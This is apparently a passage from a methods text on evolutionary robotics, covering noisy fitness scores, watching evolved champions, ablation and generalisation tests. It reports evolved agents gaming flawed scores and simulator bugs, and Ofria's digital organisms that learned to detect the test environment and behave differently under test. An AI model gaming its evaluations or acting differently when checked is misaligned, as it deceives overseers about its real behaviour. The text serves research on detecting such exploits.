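An algorithm that uses elitism can either retest the candidates it copies into the next generation or keep their old scores. Pagliuca and Nolfi recommend retesting, because otherwise one very lucky score can keep a candidate alive for many generations. Retesting is also fairer when the episodes change, since an old score from an easy set would otherwise be compared with new scores from a hard one.

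Mathematical work on very simple algorithms has led to a different view. Researchers usually study the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a single parent in the form of a string of ones and zeros. In each step it makes one mutated copy, which replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. To add noise, researchers sometimes flip a bit at random in the version of the string that gets scored, without changing the string itself.

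In *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) studied the easiest problem of this kind, in which the score is the number of ones in a string of length n. They asked how often evaluations could be noisy before the expected running time grew faster than any polynomial in n. Without rescoring, the algorithm tolerated noise in almost every evaluation. When it rescored the parent at every comparison, the tolerable noise rate was on the order of log(n)/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

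They then found an acceptance rule that makes rescoring work. The algorithm always accepts an offspring that appears better by more than one point, rarely accepts one that appears better by exactly one point, and rejects all others. With this rule, rescoring tolerated any level of this noise, a stronger result than they could prove for the algorithm without rescoring.

Antipov and Doerr (2025) argue more strongly against rescoring in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*. They study LeadingOnes, a problem where the score is the number of ones before the first zero in a string of n bits. They prove that without rescoring, the algorithm still finishes in time proportional to n², as it does without noise, even when noise affects a constant fraction of evaluations. Earlier work had shown that with rescoring, the tolerable noise rate is only of the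 order of log(n)/n².

A ten-bit string shows why. The string 1110111111 has a true score of 3, but if noise flips its only zero during scoring, the algorithm records a perfect 10. Without rescoring, that false score stays, and only an offspring that also scores 10 can replace the parent. But the string with a true score of 10 is one mutation away, so the search is likely to find it soon. Rescoring allows a more damaging mistake. If the parent is 1111111110, with a true score of 9, and noise flips its first bit during a retest, it scores 0. The algorithm then accepts any offspring, including one that has lost most of the progress. This happens often near the optimum, because nearly every bit that noise can flip is one of the leading ones.

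Antipov and Doerr also ran both versions 128 times at each of several string lengths and noise levels. With 512 bits and noise in about one evaluation in 512, the rescoring version never found the optimum within the time limit, and its best strings averaged 59% of the maximum score. The version without rescoring was about as fast as it was without noise. Even when noise affected about 63% of evaluations, it succeeded in every run but one.

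Some theoretical work also supports rescoring. Antipov and Doerr cite two analyses of an ant-colony algorithm, a method loosely modelled on how ants find routes, applied to shortest-path problems with random disturbances. The algorithm essentially failed without rescoring but was very robust with it. Whether to rescore therefore depends on the algorithm and the problem.

The case against rescoring is weaker for evolved robots than for these bit strings. Antipov and Doerr explain their result partly by saying that mutation usually changes the score more than noise does, so the search can soon produce an offspring whose true score matches the false one. In the worked example, however, the noise is twice as large as the real differences between candidates. A controller that succeeds 60% of the time can get a perfect score on six episodes, and there may be no similar controller that succeeds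 every time. The stored score would then block real improvements until another candidate got an equally lucky score.

The theory also concerns a crude form of rescoring, in which one new score replaces the old one. If a running champion is judged by the average of all its scores, as in the method of Stork and colleagues, a single bad episode lowers its score much less.

Experiments with neural networks give little support to relying on old scores, though they don't settle the question. Prellberg and Kramer scored networks on small random batches of images and rescored the elites in every generation. They also tried letting offspring inherit part of their parents' scores to smooth out the noise. In 15 repeats of each setting, inheritance either made the final networks worse or had no effect. Larger populations helped, and so did breeding from a larger share of the population, which makes it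 less likely that a few bad scores eliminate all the good candidates.

A researcher who is unsure can run the algorithm both ways with the same total number of episodes and compare the champions on new episodes. If keeping old scores produces better champions, it is the right way to search on that problem, but that doesn't justify publishing one of those old scores. Antipov and Doerr could calculate the true score of any string, and they counted a run as successful only when the algorithm had found the optimum and scored it correctly. A roboticist can't look up a controller's true performance, and usually stops after a fixed number of generations. If the run stops while the parent is 1110111111, its recorded score may be 10 out of 10 when its true score is 3. Earlier in the search, a later offspring could have corrected the error, but after the last generation it stays in the published result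 unless someone tests the champion again.

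## Watching the champion behave

A final test on new episodes removes the luck from a champion's score, but it can't reveal an exploit. The flying robot in the Tsukuba case might have flown just as well from a hundred new starting positions, giving it a high and accurate average. To learn how a controller earns its score, the researcher has to look at what it does, using video, plots of its path or measurements of its habits. Judging a controller this way instead of by its score is called behavioural review.

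### Choosing what to watch

Before watching any video, the researcher writes down what a good solution should look like and what would count as cheating. For the e-puck experiment, the note might say that a robot should search the arena, stop on the disc and stay there. Such notes guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable. Someone who has already seen a behaviour can usually think of a reason it makes sense, but a written expectation is harder to revise. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) warn about this bias in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts of evolved systems that surprised their makers.

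The next step is to choose the episodes by a fixed rule. The final test is a good source if the program saved each episode's random seed, the number that lets it replay the episode exactly. One reasonable rule is to watch three episodes drawn at random, plus those with the median, worst and best scores. The random and median episodes show ordinary behaviour, and the worst shows how the controller fails. The best is worth watching because exploits often produce the highest scores. It is poor evidence of skill, though, because a controller that succeeds in only 20% of episodes has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

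Watching whole episodes is safer than watching excerpts. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert that raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. It completed the first level in a particular sequence of moves, after which a bug stopped the game from advancing. The platforms blinked, and the player collected points while moving about with no apparent aim. A clip of only the first level would have looked like competent play.

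The researcher should also watch the champion of every run, because an exploit may turn up in only a few of them. Six one-minute episodes from each of ten champions take an hour to watch. If possible, a colleague who doesn't know the scores should watch them too. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which studied how well short clips convey an agent's abilities, removed the points, lives and level from its game videos to avoid biasing viewers.

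Plots can summarize the episodes that nobody has time to watch. A trajectory plot draws the agent's path on a map of the arena. A hundred small plots fit on a page or two, and a robot that always circles to the left is easy to spot among them. But a path doesn't show speed. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) illustrates two behaviours, driving at full speed and at a fixed lower speed, whose tracks look much the same. Marking the robot's position once a second makes the difference visible, since the marks are further apart when it drives faster.

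An occupancy map divides the arena into squares and shades each one by how long the agent spends there. One map can combine all the episodes only if they have the same layout. In the e-puck experiment the food disc moves between episodes, so a map of the arena would blur together robots sitting on discs in a hundred different places. A map centred on the food would show whether the robots stop on the disc or pass over it.

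### What viewing has revealed

The cases in the collection include flaws in the measure, bugs in the simulator and behaviour that changed under test. The best-known flawed measure comes from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in the early 1990s. He scored walking by average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. On screen, some of the creatures that scored well were tall and rigid, and they just fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which kept them moving longer. Falling turned the energy of their starting height into speed, and the score included speed from any source. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature fall and settle before he started measuring its movement.

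Fixing one flaw in a fitness function can create another. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the result was a tall tower that stood still. He changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures then scored almost ten times as well. When he watched them, he saw that they were long thin poles with a few heavy blocks on top. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

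Agents can also score well by exploiting simulator bugs. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that moved quickly across the ground, but video showed that the robots were tiny and moved by vibrating. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out, which moved the robot without using any of its energy. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

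Watching the champion can also help explain disappointing results. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a robot arm to a target, and after a change to the simulator the search took five times as long. From the scores, they could tell only that the task had become harder. When they watched the arm, they saw it turn its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The change had disabled the arm's main motor.

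Watching an agent can also show that a suspicious result is valid. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large set of gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the program reported a gait that did this. The video showed that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows, which was a valid solution.

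Behaviour that changes under test is harder to catch. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population stayed level for a while but then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received those inputs.

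Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the main one, but the rates kept rising. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the main population. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Watching the tests alone would not have exposed the problem. When a separate test decides which candidates survive, the researcher also needs to see how they behave outside it.

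These examples don't show how common such failures are, because nobody counted the experiments in which the video matched the score. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection does show that exploits have fooled experienced researchers on many kinds of task, and that looking at the behaviour often exposed them quickly. That is enough to justify their advice to view simulated solutions regularly, since a viewing takes minutes and an unnoticed exploit can invalidate a whole experiment.

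### How well people judge agents from video

Telling a good agent from a mediocre one is harder than spotting a robot that flies away. Researchers have tested how well people do it, mostly with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) trained three players of a Pac-Man game for different lengths of time. The players averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online watched video summaries of two players at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

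Every summary had five short clips, and the experiment compared three ways of choosing them. One took the first clips of play, and another drew clips at random. The third, the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, searched 50 simulated games for the moments when the choice of move mattered most. It used the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each possible move. The importance of a moment is the highest Q-value minus the lowest, so if the best move has a Q-value of 300 and the worst 20, the importance is 280. A moment when every move has about the same Q-value is not worth showing.

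Viewers' odds of picking the better player were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If viewers of the opening clips had been right half the time, odds 12 times as high would mean being right 92% of the time. The opening clips were especially misleading when viewers compared the best player with the worst, which should have been the easiest pair to separate. The best player seems to have taken more risks early, and viewers concluded that it would soon be caught.

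Important moments can resemble one another, so a second version of the algorithm also avoided showing similar clips. In a new experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice on the hardest pair were about four times as high with this version as with the original.

The viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. For the middle and best players, they were significantly more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

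Even well-chosen clips can mislead when both agents are fairly good. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The expert averaged 110,000 points, while the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. But viewers of HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to pick the better player, and several described the expert as indecisive. Amitai and Amir attribute that impression to a single clip in which the expert's frog hopped back and forth between logs.

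Their alternative shows viewers where two agents disagree. The program lets one agent play and checks at every step which action the other would have taken. When the actions differ, the second agent plays on alone for a few steps, and the program records where it ends up before returning to the point of disagreement. The summary shows the disagreements that led to the most different outcomes, with both agents on screen. Among 74 participants, those who saw these summaries did significantly better on all three pairs. The result is most convincing for the two pairs that include the expert. The ranking of the other two players rests on only ten games each, so the correct answer for that pair is uncertain.

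Clips can also mislead by coincidence. In a second experiment, 45 people judged the habits of simulated cars. One car was rewarded for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and another for driving fast in the rightmost lane. All the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the first car happened to show it in the rightmost lane, and many viewers misjudged its habits.

These experiments probably understate what a specialist can see, since the participants had only just learned the rules. They also didn't test whether people can spot exploits, because every agent was playing the game properly. But scores already rank agents well by skill. A researcher who has 100 new episodes for each of two champions should compare their average scores and use the video to see how their behaviour differs. Showing both on the same task makes this easier, as in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour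 Summaries* (2023), where each clip contained two robots driving to the same goal.

Applying HIGHLIGHTS to evolved controllers takes extra work, because a network that outputs wheel speeds directly has no Q-values. In a simulator, the researcher can save the state at a given moment, force several different actions from it in turn, let the controller continue after each, and compare the final scores. The moment is worth watching if the scores differ widely.

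### Seeing purpose, and seeing nothing

The viewer who called the frog indecisive attributed a state of mind to it, but the clip showed only a series of hops. People easily read purpose into movement, and even into bodies. Some of Krcah's evolved swimmers had small parts that looked carefully placed, such as a fin on the back that did nothing useful. The fin was the remnant of a large block that had got in the way. His program could never delete a body part, so successive mutations had shrunk the block and moved it to where it did least harm.

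A good solution can also look clumsy, so an odd appearance is a reason to investigate a controller but not to reject it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many got there by spinning in eccentric loops. The spinning robots coped better than a standard hand-designed controller with high motor speeds and with differences between individual machines, and they were less likely to get stuck in corners. A viewer might well prefer the hand-designed controller, though, because it follows a much more direct path.

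Many evolved solutions don't move, but an expert may still be able to inspect them. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert saw that the proposed layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that no geologist would accept. When a solution consists of hundreds of abstract variables, there may be no way to picture it for an expert to check.

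An agent can behave as intended for the wrong reason. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. The best ones ate the food and left the poison, so a video would have shown what the researchers hoped for. But the networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, and the networks had evolved to eat every other item. Randomising the order solved the problem, but the researchers had to examine the networks to find it.

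### Plotting a whole population

Watching the champion reveals little about the rest of the population. *VINE* (Wang, Clune and Stanley, 2018) presents a tool from Uber AI Labs that plots every candidate by what it did. The paper demonstrates the tool on a simulated humanoid learning to walk, using an algorithm that makes many slightly altered copies of one parent network, scores them, and combines them into the next parent according to their scores. Each copy is a point plotted where its walker ended up. The point's colour shows the generation, and the colour's intensity shows how the copy's score ranked within that generation.

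The fitness curve sits beside this cloud of points, so a user can see whether a jump in the curve coincides with a move to a different part of the map. Clicking on a point shows that candidate's score and details of its behaviour, and an extended version also replays the behaviour on video. The map also helps the user choose which candidates to watch. If the high scorers form two separate groups, the user can watch one from each, and a lone high scorer far from the others is an obvious one to check for an exploit.

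However, a point on the map doesn't show how a walker moved, so one that strode and one that crawled can end up in the same place. VINE can use the full path instead, recorded over 1,000 time steps, but it then has to compress 2,000 numbers into two coordinates, and different compression methods give different pictures. For the Atari game Frostbite, Wang and colleagues compressed the 128 numbers in the game's memory at the end of play. The population drifted towards clusters on the left of the plot, and they needed the videos to learn that each cluster was a different way for the game to end. They report no test of whether the tool helps people find faults, so the case for it rests on examples like these.

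### From an impression to a measurement

Two people may watch the same robot and disagree about what it is doing, so it is best to treat an impression from watching as a hypothesis. In a small study, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people tried to work out what triggered an agent's behaviour. Four of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos guessed correctly after two videos, compared with two of the eight who used an interactive tool. With groups this small, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. More importantly, four of the five video viewers found it difficult to confirm or refute their ideas, and one said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute".

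To test an impression, the researcher defines a quantity that would be high if it were true and low if it were false, and measures it on episodes that nobody has watched. For example:

| What the viewer thinks | What to measure |
|---|---|
| It gets its speed by falling over | Share of the distance covered after the first two seconds |
| It searches only one side of the arena | Share of floor squares visited |
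| The robots stay together | Average distance from the centre of the group |
| It can't make up its mind | Reversals of direction per minute |

Kraus and Kuckling use several measures of this kind to describe a swarm of three robots: its average speed, how tightly it is grouped, how long ago a robot last visited each square of a four-by-four grid, how often robots go from one coloured floor patch to another, and how long those trips take. Together, these give 23 numbers at every time step. Kraus and Kuckling use the numbers to train robots to imitate a demonstration, but one could also use them to check a viewer's description.

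A measurement also needs a baseline. If someone watches six e-puck episodes and thinks that the robot looks for food by following the walls, they could measure the share of its searching time that its centre spends within 10 cm of a wall. In an arena one metre square, that strip is about 26% of the area the centre of a 7 cm robot can reach, so a robot that wandered evenly would score about 26%. If the champion scores 70% over 100 new episodes, it does spend most of its search near the walls, but this might not be a searching strategy, because a robot that drives straight until it hits something also spends a lot of time there. Measuring a few random controllers in the same way would show how much of the 70% still needs explaining. The six episodes that suggested the idea can't count as evidence for it, for the same reason that a champion's selection score can't serve as its final result.

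When an impression is hard to reduce to a formula, two people can label the same clips independently, without knowing the scores, and the researcher can check how far they agree beyond chance. If each calls 80% of the clips "searching", they will agree on 68% of them even if they label at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Actual agreement on 80% is therefore only 12 percentage points better than chance, out of a possible 32. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses this as 12/32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

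A researcher can also test a written description of the champion's behaviour. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people read or watched a summary of an agent and then had to pick that agent out of three videos. Colleagues could do the same using the description of the champion. If they choose correctly only about a third of the time, as they would by guessing, the description is too vague or wrong.

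Once a measure exists, a researcher can add it to the fitness function, for instance by penalising speed gained from falling. The researcher then has to watch the new champions as well, as Krcah's toppling poles show.

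## Finding out what the behaviour depends on

Ellefsen's networks avoided poison only because food and poison alternated. A network that recognised poison would have looked the same on video and earned the same score until someone changed the order. Researchers tell these two kinds of network apart by ablation, which means removing or scrambling one input or part of a controller and retesting it. If scrambling the inputs that distinguish food from poison barely changes the score, the network isn't using them.

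### Three controllers with the same score

In the e-puck experiment, each of Montes-Gonzalez's three champions controls a pair of robots. Over 100 test episodes, both robots in each pair were on the food disc together 44% to 49% of the time, and the differences between champions are no larger than chance could produce.

The pairs differed in how they used the signal. Fifteen times a second, each robot either sends it or doesn't. The signal has no content, so the partner's network receives only its arrival, direction and strength. Montes-Gonzalez recorded how often the robots signalled on and off the food. He also repeated the 100 test episodes with the signal switched off, and again with every signal arriving from a random direction.

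| Champion | Signals when on the food | Signals when off the food | Normal score | Score with signal off | Score with random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food signal | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| No signal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| Beacon | 82.5% | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |

The food-signal robots send almost nothing until they reach the disc, so their signal means "I am on the food", and the partner can drive towards it. The silent robots each search alone. The beacon robots signal nearly all the time, with some interruptions on the food, so each robot can find the other. An ordinary video doesn't show the signal, so a viewer could easily miss these differences.

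In the version of the experiment with built-in reflexes, champions with nearly equal scores differed in a similar way. The three scored 0.362, 0.356 and 0.369, but only the first used the signal.

### Switching an input off or scrambling it

Switching the signal off lowered the food-signal robots' score by 0.128, or about 7.7 seconds on the food per robot. The share of episodes in which both robots reached the food fell from 86% to 53%. This particular controller relies on the signal, and without it searches less well than a controller that never used one. The drop doesn't show that communication adds 0.128 to what robots can achieve on the task, since the silent pair does about as well as the signalling pair with its signal on.

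Silence is a fair test of the food-signal robots because each normally receives nothing while its partner is still searching. It is a much less fair test of the beacon robots, which receive a signal almost all the time. A network can come to depend on a constant input even if the input carries no information. Suppose the neuron driving a wheel adds up its inputs, turning the wheel forwards when the total is positive and backwards when it is negative. If the constant signal contributes +0.8 and everything else −0.5, the total is +0.3 and the wheel turns forwards. With the signal off, the total is −0.5 and the wheel reverses, even if the robot never used the signal to find anything. Montes-Gonzalez therefore warns against taking the beacon's fall to 0.103 at face value.

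Scrambling is the better control here because signals still arrive at the usual rate and only their true direction is missing. The beacon robots' score fell to 0.203, so they steer by the direction of the signal.

Switching an input off can also miss an effect. One controller with built-in reflexes scored 0.257 normally, 0.268 with the signal off, and 0.195 with random directions. The drop with random directions suggests that the robots were responding to the signal, though they apparently gained nothing from it.

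But scrambling can exaggerate what an input is worth, because it replaces true information with false information. The food-signal robots did worse with random directions than with silence, presumably because they drove the wrong way. Replaying signals recorded in a different episode would be gentler, because it would keep their normal rhythm and gradual changes of direction.

Neither of Montes-Gonzalez's ablations tests whether the gaps in the beacon matter. The beacon robots signal less on the food than off it, so a gap could itself indicate to the partner that the sender has found food. One could test this by filling the gaps while keeping the direction correct.

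Supplying the same information by a different route can also show what a signal is for. In one extra run, Montes-Gonzalez gave the networks a compass that showed the direction and nearness of the food. Signalling fell below 1.5% across the population by generation 65 and to zero by generation 90. The champion scored 0.928, and neither switching the signal off nor scrambling it had any effect. This is good evidence that the signal was useful because it helped robots find the food, although it comes from a single run.

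### What happens when conditions change

Montes-Gonzalez then tested the same champions in an arena 1.5 metres square, with episodes of 90 seconds. The disc stayed the same size, so it covered about 1.4% of the floor instead of 3.1%. The food-signal robots lost 5% of their score, the beacon robots lost 23% and the silent robots lost 36%. The food-signal robots probably lost the least because only one of them has to find the disc by searching, whereas each silent robot has to find it for itself.

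Montes-Gonzalez also evolved three new controllers in the larger arena from the start, and the same three strategies appeared. The food signal scored 0.551, no signal 0.387 and the beacon 0.229. He writes that the strategies came out in the same order in both tests, but his figures don't support this. The losses of 5%, 23% and 36% in the other test imply scores of roughly 0.56 for the food signal, 0.46 for the beacon and 0.37 for no signal, which puts the beacon second instead of last. The food signal scored highest in both tests, but it is still unclear whether a beacon is better than no signal in a large arena, since each test had only one controller of each kind.

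Physical robots can have such hidden differences as well. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved controllers for a camera-equipped robot that hung from a moving frame, and scored it for approaching a white paper target. When they replaced the paper with a white cylinder and pushed it around, one controller made the robot follow it, which the scoring had not required. Other controllers relied on features of the room besides the target. When the robot started from a different place or the target moved, they tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls.

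### Looking inside the network

Ablating inputs shows which information a controller uses, but researchers have to study the network itself to learn how it uses that information. *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992) compared two networks that had evolved separately for the same task. A simulated robot with two light sensors started near the edge of a round arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling, and it scored points for time spent near the centre. Both the network and the direction the sensors pointed were evolved.

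Both robots drove to the centre and stayed there, one by spinning on the spot and the other by driving in tight circles. To find out how, Cliff and colleagues first removed units whose output went nowhere. They then recorded the activity of every remaining unit while the robot drove, and removed those that played no part in steering by sight. They also switched off the random noise in the simulated neurons, after checking that the robot still performed nearly as well, and redrew the remaining network as a simpler diagram.

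The spinning robot's sensors pointed almost straight ahead, 6 degrees either side of its midline. In bright light, one unit blocked the units that made the robot spin, so the robot kept moving. At the centre, the sensors took in more of the dark wall and received less light, so the unit stopped blocking the others. The circling robot's sensors pointed 60 degrees to either side, and it used only the right one because the left sensor's signal was never strong enough to affect the rest of the network.

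Covering the left sensor should therefore make no difference to the circling robot, which nobody could have guessed from its score. The analysis also exposed a weakness in both robots. They estimated their position from light levels that depended on the ratio of wall height to floor width, and neither had driven in an arena with different proportions.

Looking inside a controller can also reveal that it depends on a mistake. When Harvey and colleagues analysed the robot that followed the cylinder, they found that a software error had turned one of its touch-sensor inputs into a source of random noise. The evolved circuit that made the robot turn and search for the target used this noise, so fixing the error might have broken the controller.

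Sometimes a plausible explanation fails when researchers check it against the records. Montes-Gonzalez found that the built-in avoidance reflex treated a robot's partner as an obstacle. In the version with fixed priorities, the reflex had fired before only 5 of 46 departures from the food, so robots pushing each other away cannot explain most of them. The main problem seems to have been that the built-in behaviours interrupted the network's search, taking control about a third of the time, mostly away from the food.

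### How far a full analysis can go

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a single evolved agent in much greater detail. The agent moves left and right along the floor while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds, using seven distance sensors and a network of 14 neurons. It averaged 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. Part of the difference came from two bands of starting positions between those 24, where it often failed to catch circles.

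Beer first tested which features of the objects mattered. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two shapes differ only at the diamond's corners. Adding a corner to either side of the circle made the agent avoid it, while adding one at the bottom made little difference. The agent was mainly measuring width. It caught objects up to about 33 units wide and avoided most wider ones, but it also caught some that were about 40 units wide, only slightly narrower than the diamond.

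To explain this odd result, Beer treated the agent and the falling object as one dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities whose present values determine how they will change. The agent swings from side to side under the object, overshooting the middle each time because its neurons take time to respond. In one region near the middle, the network's commands would bring the agent to a stop if it stayed there long enough. With a circle, the agent enters this region on its fourth pass, stops and makes the catch. With a wider object, the region begins higher up, and the agent can get trapped on an earlier pass, as it does on the third pass with objects about 40 units wide.

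If this explanation was right, even wider objects should trap the agent on its second and first passes. Beer tested this with diamonds up to 100 units wide, though those used in evolution were about 42. The agent started catching them again at about 48 units and then at about 59, close to the widths he had calculated. Correctly predicting how the agent responds to objects it had never encountered is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting behaviour already observed.

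Beer also removed one neuron, a form of ablation known as a lesion. The neuron's connections suggested that it would hardly ever be active. Without it, the agent's score for avoiding diamonds stayed at about 99%, but its score for catching circles fell from 95.08% to 88.77%. The neuron had a small but crucial effect at one moment in the behaviour. An average over both shapes would have fallen by only about three points, hiding that nearly all the damage was to catching circles. Lesions can also miss a part that matters. If either of two neurons can trigger a turn, removing one at a time changes nothing, so the researcher has to remove both to see their effect.

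In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT student paper, Fitzpatrick evolved new agents for Beer's task. He first tried blinding each sensor in turn, but the results were hard to interpret because the agent also needed its sensors to approach the object. He then let one sensor at a time detect the opposite shape, so that a diamond looked like a circle to that sensor alone. These results were much clearer because the sensor still helped the agent approach, and its reading changed only where the two shapes differed. For an object starting on the right, only two of the seven sensors mattered much. Fitzpatrick could make the agent approach an object or flee from it by artificially changing the gap between the times when these two sensors were active.

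Every agent Fitzpatrick evolved used width in some way, although he thought Beer had intended the task to require telling smooth shapes from pointed ones. The agent he analysed fled from a circle as wide as a diamond and approached a diamond as narrow as a circle. Two agents can use the same cue but work differently. When Fitzpatrick swapped the shape during the fall, his agent responded only if the swap came early enough. Beer's agent appeared to commit and then change course several times, and its response could still change late in the fall.

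### When the extra work is worthwhile

Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) describe simulations as "opaque thought experiments". In a thought experiment, we work out what follows from a set of assumptions. A simulation's results also follow from its assumptions, but not in an obvious way. If robots evolve to signal, we know that signalling can arise under the conditions in the program, but not which of those conditions were responsible. The compass experiment gives part of the answer by changing one condition and leaving the others alone.

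Philosophers disagree about where the opacity comes from. According to Beisbart (2021), Paul Humphreys argued that it arises roughly because nobody can know all the computational steps. With small evolved networks, though, researchers can record every step and still not understand the result. Fitzpatrick had the activity of all five intermediate neurons in his agent, but all five correlated with the object's width, so he couldn't tell from the correlations which neurons mattered. He then nudged each neuron at different moments and found that only two could change the agent's response, and only during a short period.

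A full analysis takes a lot of work. Beer's article fills 35 journal pages and deals mainly with one agent of 14 neurons. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, calls it a "tour de force", which is fair and also suggests how unusual such an analysis is. Beer wanted to give debates about cognition a concrete example, but few engineering projects could justify the effort. Even the e-puck network, with its 1,768 adjustable numbers, would be much harder to analyse.

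Ablating an input takes far less time than studying the mechanism. In the e-puck simulation, testing a champion for another 200 episodes, half with the signal off and half with it scrambled, takes less than two minutes. That is enough to support a claim that the robots use the signal, and a record of when they send it shows what it means. An engineer who wants to know whether a controller works in a larger arena can simply test it there. Studying the mechanism is worthwhile when tests can't explain why a controller fails, when someone needs a safe prediction about untested conditions, or when the claim is about how the controller works.

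### One champion and its population

Even a complete analysis of a champion may not describe the rest of its population. Montes-Gonzalez notes that his conclusions about behaviour are based on the champion of each run. Because teammates share a genome, a signalling robot never has to work with a silent one, so teams with different strategies could coexist in one population. The strategies scored almost equally in the small arena, so luck in the 12 selection episodes could have decided which one the champion used.

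The risk is smaller when members of the population are near copies of each other. Cliff and colleagues report that the genomes within each of their two populations had become fairly similar by the end, so other members probably worked much like the champions.

But a champion's performance may not show what its population can do. Harvey and colleagues first evolved their robot to approach a white wall, then used the twelfth generation to start evolving it for a much narrower target. The controller that had been best at approaching the wall did very poorly on the new task, where another member of the same population did best. Someone who had tested only the champion would have underestimated how well the population was prepared for the new task.

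Surveying a whole population needn't take long. Testing all 48 genomes in the last generation of an e-puck run for 20 episodes in each of three conditions, with the signal normal, off and scrambled, would take 2,880 episodes, or about 24 minutes. Twenty episodes are too few to rank the controllers precisely, but they would show whether most of the population relied on the signal as heavily as the beacon robots did. Recording how often each genome signals on and off the food in the same episodes would also reveal weaker or rarer strategies.

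## Testing outside the conditions of evolution

Nearly every test so far ran in the simulator where the controller evolved, so a controller could pass them all and still fail elsewhere. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues point out that researchers usually score evolving controllers in one environment or a few, which doesn't guarantee good performance in a new one. They distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with conditions close to those of evolution, from generalisation to conditions that differ more. Much of the field's work has dealt only with robustness.

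### From cheap tests to costly ones

Tests under new conditions differ enormously in cost, so it makes sense to run the cheapest first. For the e-puck task, they might look like this:

| Test | Example | Cost of 100 one-minute episodes |
|---|---|---|
| New starting states | Both robots start with their noses in the same corner | Under a minute of computing |
| Added noise | One wheel runs 5% too fast for a whole episode | Under a minute of computing |
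| Changed arena | A larger floor, or a few obstacles | About a minute of computing |
| Second simulator | The same network in a three-dimensional physics engine | More computing, and perhaps days of programming |
| Physical robots | Two real e-pucks | 100 minutes of driving, plus the time to reset the robots |

The added noise should include steady errors as well as rapid ones. Suppose a robot with wheels 5 cm apart drives at 10 cm per second with nothing to correct its course. If one wheel's speed is off by about 5%, with a new random error ten times a second, the errors mostly cancel, and after a minute the heading is typically wrong by about 14 degrees. If the same wheel is 5% too fast for the whole minute, the robot turns through nearly a full circle. Real motors make both kinds of error, and a controller that handles rapid errors may still fail when the error is steady.

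In the third test, it helps to change one thing at a time. The larger arena that separated the e-puck champions also came with longer episodes, so it is harder to tell which change mattered. The first three tests are easier to run than the last two, and a failure in any of them can make the last two unnecessary. But a controller that passes the first three may still fail the others, mainly because the first three all use the same simulator.

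### The reality gap

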